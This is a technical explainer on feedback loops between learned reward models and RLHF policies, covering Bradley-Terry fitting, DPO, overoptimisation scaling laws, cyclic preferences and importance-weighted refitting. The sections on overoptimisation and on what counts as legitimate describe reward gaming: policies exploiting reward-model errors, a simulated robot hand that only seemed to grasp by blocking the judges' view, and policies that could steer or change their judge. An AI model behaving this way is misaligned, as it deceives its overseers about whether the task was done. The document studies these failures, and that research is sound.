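# Feedback loops between a learned reward model and the policy trained on it

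## How a reward is learned from comparisons and where the loop closes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. People say which of two outputs they prefer, over many pairs. A reward model learns to predict those choices and gives each output a numerical score. The AI system then trains to produce outputs that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers have since used it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

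The system being trained is called the policy, and people usually compare pairs of its outputs. When the policy changes, the pairs change too. A reward model fitted to the new pairs scores outputs differently, and training on those scores changes the policy again. After a few rounds, it is no longer obvious that the reward model measures what people prefer.

### From comparisons to a reward

A policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. For a robot or a game player, $x$ is a state and $y$ is an action. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a judge's choice between them. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user, or a stand-in for a person, such as another model.

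Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the choices come about. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the result.

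Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. With $y^w$ for the winner and $y^l$ for the loser of each of $n$ comparisons, the loss to minimise is

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the winner 3 points above the loser and about 3.05 when it scores the winner 3 points below, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. Human judges make mistakes even on easy pairs, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time.

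For language models, developers usually take a pretrained model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that if the rest of the network stays fixed, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. They also stress that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a score of 4.2 can't be interpreted by itself.

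The Bradley-Terry model can also describe the judge inaccurately. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A judge always values action A at 1. The judge values action B at 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlooks its merit on the other 60% and values it at 0. B's average value is 4, yet A wins most of the comparisons, so the fitted reward will rank A higher. When no reward function that the model can represent reproduces the judge's preferences exactly, the model is misspecified, and more data will not fix that.

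### From a reward to a policy

Training the policy to maximise the fitted reward alone tends to go badly. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without any restraint often drift into nonsensical text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before RLHF began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

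The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point but limits how much it can change to increase reward.

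This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

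Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approach this optimum step by step. The formula is still the best guide to how reward errors affect the policy. If the reward model overestimates one response by 0.5, the error multiplies that response's odds against any correctly scored rival by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is about 1.6 when $\beta = 1$ and about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$. A modest reward error can therefore greatly change what the policy produces, and so what the judge sees next.

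The formula also runs backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is a reward that anyone can read off a policy: $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference policy did. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts this implied reward into the comparison loss and trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ on it directly:

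$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), one network serves as both policy and reward model, so there is no separate reinforcement learning stage. The feedback loop can remain if the comparisons come from the policy being trained. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a study of why language models call external tools for questions they can answer without them, uses DPO in rounds and samples each round's comparisons from the policy that the previous round produced.

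### The loop as two maps

Write $F$ for everything that leads from a policy to a reward: sample pairs of responses, put them to the judge, minimise the loss. Write $G$ for the step from a reward to a policy. One turn of the loop is then

$$r_{t+1} = F(\pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = G(r_{t+1})$$

The judge appears only inside $F$, so $G$ can use only the preference information in the reward model. If $F$ returned the judge's true reward differences no matter which policy supplied the pairs, $G(F(\pi))$ would be the same policy for every $\pi$, and the loop would settle after one iteration. All the difficulty comes from the ways $F$ depends on $\pi$, the first being that the judge sees only what the policy samples.

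The loop stops changing the policy when $G(F(\pi)) = \pi$, meaning that judging the policy's outputs, refitting the reward model, and retraining returns the same policy. This condition makes the policy and the reward consistent with each other, but it does not guarantee that the reward matches the judge's preferences.

$G$ also depends on the choice of reference policy. Some developers keep the original reference policy throughout, and others replace it each round with the latest policy. With replacement, the effect of the reward accumulates over rounds. If the reward never changed, $k$ rounds would give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(k\,r/\beta)$, the same as a single round with a penalty $1/k$ as large.

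The training schedule determines how often the loop repeats. The simplest schedule fits the reward model once and freezes it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe many others copied, worked roughly like this. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, then about 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) observe that teams often run the two stages independently and assume that a rising reward means an improving model. When the reward model is frozen, the loop stays open because changes in the policy don't lead to changes in the reward model.

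Iterated RLHF closes the loop at intervals. Developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy further. Meta documented five such rounds for Llama 2. Lambert writes that leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, but that the developers of the most complex ones have not released full details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of those rounds involve refitting a reward model. Many rounds now use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, which do not require a reward fitted to preferences.

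The third schedule has no rounds. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time: the policy acted and trained on the current reward, a selection step sent pairs of clips to a judge, and the reward model kept fitting all the comparisons gathered so far. The reward therefore changes while the policy is learning from it, which is called non-stationarity. For this reason, they chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and which others had already used successfully with changing rewards.

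### What a frozen reward model costs

Overoptimisation is training on a reward model past the point where its score keeps rising but the judge's approval falls. Measuring it with people is expensive, since every point on the curve needs many fresh human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by replacing the people. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, played the judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy and looked up the gold score at every stage, something no experiment with human judges could afford. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score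 followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before training and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, hence a later and higher peak. The KL penalty, perhaps surprisingly, did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

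They also used the curve to estimate how much refitting the reward model would help. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and distances add up, then covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds because the predicted gain grows without limit. But it gives a reason to expect iterated rounds to beat a frozen reward.

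*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the gain achievable with a frozen reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation adds nothing, and squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The measured peaks fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fits about as well. All the comparisons came from a fixed reference policy, so the law describes only the fit-once schedule. The paper leaves adaptive collection, where the pairs come from the policy as it trains, to future work, so it doesn't measure what the loop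 can add.

A gold reward model is convenient because it scores consistently, but in some respects it can make a proxy reward model look better than human judges would. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people want, and that their design leaves out this gap. They add that reward models may share errors, in which case a proxy would agree with the gold model more closely than with a person.

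### Collecting comparisons while the policy learns

Christiano and colleagues had faced the problem five years earlier. They used clips one or two seconds long, which a contractor could compare in three to five seconds, and needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They collected most of this feedback early and reduced the rate during training, so that the reward model was decent from the start and could still adapt as the agent reached new situations.

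To find out whether the later questions mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version with all the questions at the beginning, and it did poorly. The mix of situations an agent encounters changes as it learns, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same volley over and over. This may be because the early clips, from an agent playing almost at random, showed many lost points and very few won ones. They concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

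This evidence is more suggestive than decisive. The labels in these runs came from the game's score rather than from people, each Atari curve averages three runs, and the Pong failure appeared only some of the time. Language models also start out much better than random play, so their first outputs give a reward model far more information about good answers. The gold-model experiments indicate that a frozen reward still fails with language models, but later.

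Collecting comparisons during training also has a drawback, which Casper and colleagues describe as one side of a dilemma. A reward model fitted on offline data will probably generalise badly to the outputs that the policy learns to produce. But if the reward model is fitted jointly with the policy, on the policy's own samples, the system becomes prone to what they call "auto-induced distributional shift". Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they are hard to correct with new feedback once the policy has stopped generating varied alternatives.

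They class the problem as tractable, so better methods within RLHF could handle it. The usual remedy is to gather fresh labels after a certain number of policy updates. Doing this too often wastes much of the information in each batch of labels, while doing it too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They add that developers will find it hard to notice this shift without labelled data from those regions.

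### What "legitimate" could mean

Whether it is appropriate to let the policy take part in fitting its own reward depends on the goal of the fit, and there are at least three possible goals.

In the statistical sense, the question is whether the fitted reward still converges on the judge's preferences as comparisons accumulate. In the practical sense, it is whether judges prefer the resulting policy in fresh comparisons. In the incentive sense, it is whether the policy can gain by steering what the reward model learns instead of producing what the judge prefers. Theorists call a learning process riggable if the agent can shift the expected result of that process through its choice of policy.

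A reward model that describes the judge more accurately is not always better to train on. Aouad and colleagues recount a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic, and so less accurate, estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses. Passing the incentive test doesn't guarantee good training either. A frozen reward model passes automatically, since the policy can't alter it, but training on one produced the endless Pong volleys in Christiano and colleagues' work. Casper and colleagues cite a case in which a simulated robot hand, in training to grasp an object, learned to move into the judges' line of sight so that it only seemed to be grasping. A reward model could predict those judges' choices perfectly and still reward the trick.

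The policy can enter the fitting of the reward in several roles, and a single training system may combine them:

- Choosing the questions. The policy generates the responses that the judge compares, and so settles which parts of the space of outputs get any judgement at all.
- Weighting the answers. The comparisons already exist, and the fit counts each one more or less heavily according to how probable its responses are under the current policy.
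- Entering the loss. The reward model's training objective contains a term for the behaviour or performance of the policy that trains on it, alongside or in place of the error in predicting choices.
- Supplying labels or features. The policy, or the reward model itself, decides which response wins, with no new judgement from outside (self-labelling), or the policy's internal representations become inputs to the reward model.
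- Changing the judge. The policy's outputs alter what the judge sees, believes or wants, and through that the answers that the judge gives.

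## Why the fitted reward depends on the policy that produced the comparisons

When the policy only chooses which comparisons the judge sees, and the judge answers each one honestly, a lopsided choice slows the reward model's learning but does no other harm if three conditions hold. Otherwise, comparisons from two different policies can produce different fitted rewards, even with the same judge and unlimited answers.

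### When the sampling policy makes no difference

Take a single prompt and unlimited comparisons, with a policy $\pi$ supplying both responses independently. Let $p(y,y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $q(y,y') = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ be the probability that the reward model predicts. The comparison loss becomes

$$L_\pi(r) = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,\big[-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)\big]$$

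The policy appears only in the weights $\pi(y)\pi(y')$. The bracketed term depends on the judge and the reward model, and it is smallest when $q = p$.

Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that some true reward $r^*$ gives $p = \sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))$ for every pair. Suppose also that the reward model can represent $r^*$ and that $\pi$ gives every response nonzero probability. Then $r^*$ minimises every bracket at once, whatever their weights. Any other minimiser must also match $p$ on every pair, so it can differ from $r^*$ only by a constant for each prompt.

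The sampling policy still affects how fast the estimate improves. In the theory that Liu and colleagues survey, a comparison carries information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so evenly matched pairs are the most informative. In 100,000 comparisons on one prompt, a response with probability 1 in 1,000 appears about 200 times. If those comparisons are against evenly matched rivals, the standard error of its estimated reward is about 0.14. With $\beta = 0.1$, an overestimate of that size multiplies the response's odds by about 4. A response with probability 1 in 100,000 appears only about twice, and two judgements provide almost no information about its reward.

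### Dropping the conditions one at a time

If the policy never produces a response, the data place no constraint on its reward, and the score there is whatever the network happens to extrapolate. Gaps between groups of responses cause the same trouble. Liu and colleagues note that the precision of the estimate depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. If every comparison pits a short answer against a short one or a long answer against a long one, no quantity of data will reveal how short answers compare with long ones. (Independent draws from one policy avoid this in the limit, since every pair eventually turns up.)

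A reward model that is too simple to represent the true rewards causes a different failure, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge perfectly. Suppose short, medium and long answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step in length. If the policy writes mostly short and medium answers, the best fit adds nearly 1 per step, which pushes the policy toward longer answers. If it writes mostly medium and long answers, the best fit subtracts nearly 1 per step, which pushes it toward shorter ones.

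The remaining condition is the Bradley-Terry model itself. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that when it fails, the best reward must depend on the sampling policy. Their proof begins by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one response's reward to zero. For every response $y$ that the policy can produce, this gives

$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma\big(r^\pi(y) - r^\pi(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,p(y,y')$$

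where $r^\pi$ is the best reward under $\pi$. On the right is the response's true average win rate against the policy's own output, and on the left is the win rate that the reward model predicts. So the fit gets every response's average right, and it may get individual pairs wrong as long as the errors cancel.

Suppose $r^\pi$ incorrectly predicts how often $y$ beats $z$, and we form a new policy by mixing a small fraction $\delta$ of extra $z$ into $\pi$. The true win rate of $y$ against the new policy is $(1-\delta)$ times its win rate against $\pi$, plus $\delta\,p(y,z)$. The win rate that $r^\pi$ predicts changes in the same way, but with the wrong value for $p(y,z)$. The true and predicted win rates agreed under $\pi$ but differ under the new policy, so $r^\pi$ is no longer the best reward, and at least one reward difference has to change.

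Munos and colleagues did this with $\delta = 1/2$. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, extended the proof to any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The extension matters because the policy moves in small steps during training, and under misspecification a shift of any size towards a misjudged response changes the best-fitting reward.

### A model that takes both responses

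Munos and colleagues contrast a reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and returns the probability that the judge prefers the first. An ideal preference model can set $q = p$ for each pair separately. This minimises every bracket in the loss, as $r^*$ did, so the best fit again doesn't depend on the weights, and this result doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption.

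Intuitively, a reward model has to average a response's results against many other responses into one number. The policy affects which of those other responses count most, because it produces them. A preference model takes both responses as input, so it doesn't need to average.

Munos and colleagues limit the claim to the ideal case. With finite data or an imperfect network, a preference model will be more accurate where the comparisons are dense, so it will still depend on the sampling policy. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model. They also expect that developers could keep a preference model from round to round and add data to it, whereas a reward model would need to be completely relearned. Their text summarisation experiment compared the final policies and did not measure how much either kind of model changed with the sampling policy.

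### Three responses that never settle

The dependence can be severe when preferences are cyclic. For example, a judge might prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8, and C to A with probability 0.6. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Suppose the policy produces B almost all the time. A comparison of A with C needs two rare draws at once, so nearly all the informative comparisons pit A or C against B. The reward model then has two reward differences to choose and two win rates to match, and it can match both exactly:

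$$r(A)-r(B) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad r(C)-r(B) = \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx -1.39$$

A gets the highest score and C the lowest. These scores imply that the judge would prefer A to C 94% of the time, but the judge actually prefers C 60% of the time. The comparisons that would reveal the error are too rare to affect the fit.

The same calculation for the other two starting points, with the common response set to zero each time, gives:

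| Policy mostly produces | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | A |
| A | 0 | −1.39 | 0.41 | C |
| C | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0 | B |

This also happens with less extreme policies. If the policy produces B 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the best fit gives A a reward of about 1.2 and C about −1.2. The rankings in the other two rows also hold at 90%.

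The loop closes when each fitted reward is used to train the next policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, $\beta = 0.1$, and each new policy is the exact KL-penalised optimum. A reward lead of 1.39 then multiplies a response's odds by about a million, and a lead of 0.41 multiplies them by about 58, so each round gives at least 98% of the probability to the response with the highest reward. A policy that mostly produces B leads to one that mostly produces A, then C, then B again. Each round depends only on the policy before it, so the cycle repeats forever. More data can't break the cycle, because every refit already uses unlimited comparisons. A large enough KL penalty would break it, because the policy would then barely respond to the reward.

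Each round would also look like progress to anyone who tested the new policy against the previous one. The judge would prefer the new policy about 80% of the time in the first round, 60% in the second and 80% in the third, but after the third round the policy would be back where it started.

Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but a group can have them even if none of its members does. In their example, three people each rank three responses consistently, yet a randomly chosen member prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. The group case is more relevant here because reward models usually learn from the pooled judgments of many annotators.

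A group of people with fixed rankings couldn't produce the probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. Each person's ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 2, and these add up to 2.2. But the top response still changes in the same order when each probability is 2/3, which such a group could produce.

For cases like this, Munos and colleagues replace the highest-scoring policy with a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here the equilibrium produces A and C with probability 3/7 each and B with probability 1/7. Against that mixture, every response wins exactly half its comparisons.

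Misspecification doesn't always produce a cycle. Nath and colleagues give a milder case in which the judge prefers the second response to the first with probability 0.9, prefers the third to the first with probability 2/3, and is indifferent between the second and third. The comparisons with the first response imply that the second should score about 1.5 above the third, but the direct comparison implies a tie. If the policy mostly produces the first response, the fitted gap is about 1.5, and if it mostly produces the third, the gap is about zero. The second response is at or near the top either way, so the policy isn't pushed into a cycle, but it can still give the third response far too little probability.

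Nath and colleagues report that in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the two responses had equal scores. They treat such near-ties as something the Bradley-Terry model can't capture. That seems too strong, since the model can represent a tie with equal rewards. A tie is a problem for the model only when the two responses fare differently against a third, and the 17% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

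### Reweighting old comparisons

If the best-fitting reward changes with the policy, a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs goes out of date as soon as training begins. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimisation as a consequence of this.

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the comparisons and $\pi_t$ the policy at a later step of training. As data accumulate, the usual fit converges to $r_0$, the best reward under $\pi_0$. What the next policy update needs is $r_t$, the best reward under $\pi_t$. By definition

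$$L_{\pi_t}(r_0) \;\ge\; L_{\pi_t}(r_t)$$

and the gap does not shrink as the dataset grows. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because it converges to the wrong target. The policy updates computed from it generally inherit the problem, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model cannot represent the judge's true reward, and the argument depends on that assumption. If the reward model could represent the true reward, and the Bradley-Terry model held, $r_0$ and $r_t$ would be the same reward and the gap would be zero.

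One remedy is to collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs, which costs more. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and change how much each one counts, a technique called importance weighting. Each comparison gets a weight equal to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_t(y^w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y^l \mid x)\,P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_0(y^w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^l \mid x)\,P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_t(y^w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^l \mid x)}$$

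The judge's choice probability is unknown, but it cancels out of the formula because it depends on the two responses and not on which policy wrote them. It stays the same however common the pair becomes. The remaining terms are all probabilities that the language models can compute.

In the A-B-C example, suppose the old policy produced B 90% of the time, the current one produces A 90% of the time, and each policy's other two responses have a probability of 5% each. Comparisons of A with C then get a weight of 18, those of A with B get 1, and those of B with C get about 0.06. With enough data, the weighted fit ranks C highest, as would a fit to fresh comparisons from the current policy.

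Importance weighting estimates the reward that best describes the judge on what the policy now produces. When the reward model is misspecified, that reward depends on the policy, so even perfect weights would reproduce the cycle. Ackermann and colleagues say that their correction removes one cause of inconsistency but doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

The formula requires the old policy's probabilities as well as the new one's. Weighted preference optimization (WPO), an earlier variant of DPO, uses only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the old policy made all responses equally likely. In the A-B-C case, WPO would still rank A first, because the old policy's many A-B comparisons would still dominate. They describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO, but in their results it beat DPO in three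 of six settings and lost in the other three.

### The price of large weights

A few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the fit, and then the estimate depends on a handful of judgements. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that makes this cost explicit. Let $\tilde r$ be the weighted fit to $n$ comparisons, $W$ the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure),

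$$L_{\pi_t}(\tilde r) - L_{\pi_t}(r_t) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

$\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model could fit random noise on $n$ comparisons. For well-behaved models it goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the weighted fit converges to the right target. Setting $W = 1$ gives the bound for ordinary fitting, where the policy doesn't change. If $W$ doubles, a developer needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second term fixed.

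For language models, $W$ can be enormous because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model generates in sequence. Suppose a response has 106 tokens, the length in the paper's chatbot experiments, and training has made each token 10% more probable. The whole response is then about 24,000 times more probable, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of nearly 600 million. The bound is only an upper limit, but with weights that large, no preference dataset is big enough to make it informative.

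Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights. They replace the old policy in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy, then raise the ratio to the power 0.001. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, because retraining it after every policy update would take too much computation.

### What produced the improvement

Ackermann and colleagues used the weights without flattening in a toy problem that matches the situation the theory describes. The policy picked points on a plane, the true reward had many peaks and valleys, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too small to represent them. Ordinary training improved the true reward for a while and then made it worse. Reweighting the same comparisons every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum within three rounds.

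The experiments with language models are harder to interpret. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses and later judged the trained policies against reference responses. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model summarising Reddit posts, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons and the full method won 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Larger models also gained on this task, though those results come from single runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the full method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. No people judged the outputs in either set-up.

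The full method changes more than the weights. With each new reward model, it also makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and it resets PPO's value function (its running estimate of the reward to expect). Ackermann and colleagues tested these two changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one run each:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function reset | 60.0% |
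| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Changing the reference effectively loosens the KL penalty, so Ackermann and colleagues also tuned the penalty's strength in ordinary PPO. Tuning helped, but PPO still performed worse than the full method.

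That leaves about 4 points for the reweighted reward model, and the weights probably do not explain them. The mixture in the denominator keeps the ratio below 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023, so no comparison can be weighted more than 0.23% above normal. A pair that has become $10^{43}$ times less probable still has a weight of about 0.9. Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for a response of 106 tokens that would require an exponent of about 0.009, nine times larger. The second and third reward models are therefore trained on almost the same data as the first, with almost the same weights.

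Retraining might also help because a new reward model may make different mistakes from the old one, and the policy has not yet learned to exploit them. Testing this would require a run that retrains the reward model at the same points with every weight set to exactly one, and that run is missing. The results for other exponents don't settle the question. Win rates for exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no clear trend. PPO's own win rate on this task was 59.6% in one comparison and 64.4% in another, so a difference of 4 points between single runs could easily be noise.

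The language-model results are therefore good evidence for the whole recipe under a model judge, and weak evidence for importance weighting.

### Where the old data are nearly empty

Importance weighting requires that the old policy could have produced any response the current policy produces. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models meet this requirement automatically, because they give every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. That is enough for a theorem about unlimited data, but not for a dataset of 278,000 pairs, because only comparisons in the dataset can be weighted. If the old policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a particular response, the chance that the response appears anywhere in a dataset of that size is about 1 in 1,800, even if every pair came from the same prompt.

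The correction becomes less reliable as the policy changes, which is also when it is most needed. Early in training, the two policies overlap, the weights are moderate, and the original reward model is still fairly accurate. Later, the policy writes responses unlike most in the dataset, and the weighted fit depends on the few old comparisons that resemble them. Flattening the weights makes the estimate more stable but gives up most of the correction. Learning how the judge rates the policy's new responses then requires new judgements.

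## How the loop can preserve its own errors

New judgements correct the reward model only on responses that the policy still produces. If the reward model scores a good response too low, training makes that response rarer, fewer comparisons include it, and the low score can persist round after round. A reward error is self-reinforcing when it makes the policy avoid the responses whose judgement would correct it.

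A self-reinforcing error can begin as ordinary sampling error in a small dataset. Sampling error shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate, but here nearly all the new comparisons are about responses the error doesn't affect. Overoptimisation differs because it draws the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too high, so fresh judgements of those responses reveal the gap between score and approval. A self-reinforcing error may leave no such gap, because the reward model can predict the judge's choices well on everything the policy now writes.

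A self-reinforcing error can arise even when the judge is perfectly consistent, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and the reward model could represent the true reward, because the number of comparisons is finite. The cycle among A, B and C, by contrast, needed preferences that no reward function could reproduce.

### How a good response disappears

Suppose a chatbot can handle an ambiguous request by asking a clarifying question or by guessing what the user meant, and the reference policy does each half the time. The true reward for asking is 1 higher than for guessing, so the judge prefers asking 73% of the time. But the reward model scores asking 1 lower than guessing.

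At the KL-penalised optimum, the odds that the policy asks a clarifying question rather than guessing are $e^{-1/\beta}$. Only a pair with one response of each kind can reveal the error, and two independent samples form such a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a clarifying question.

| $\beta$ | Share of clarifying questions | Revealing pairs expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
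| 1 | 27% | 393 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 210 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 0.09 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, 35 pairs are enough to correct the reward model. The judge should choose the clarifying question in about 26 of them, while the reward model predicts about 9, so a refit on these pairs will get the sign right and the next policy will recover. At $\beta = 0.1$, 1,000 pairs have only about a 9% chance of including even one that helps, and a developer would have to collect about 390,000 pairs to get 35 that do.

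The original mistake doesn't require much bad luck. If the first dataset has only four pairs that contrast the two kinds of response, clarifying questions will lose at least three of them about 6% of the time. Losing exactly three gives a fitted gap of −1.1. A dataset that covers 200 kinds of request, with only four such pairs for each, would start with about a dozen such errors.

Whether the error persists depends on how the developer refits the reward model. If the old comparisons stay in the dataset, or the new reward model starts from the old one's weights, the error will probably remain. If the developer trains a fresh network on only the new comparisons, the data will barely constrain the difference in reward between the two kinds of response. A fitting method that shrinks unsupported differences towards zero would then bring clarifying questions back, but the new model would also lose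 any correct information in the old comparisons.

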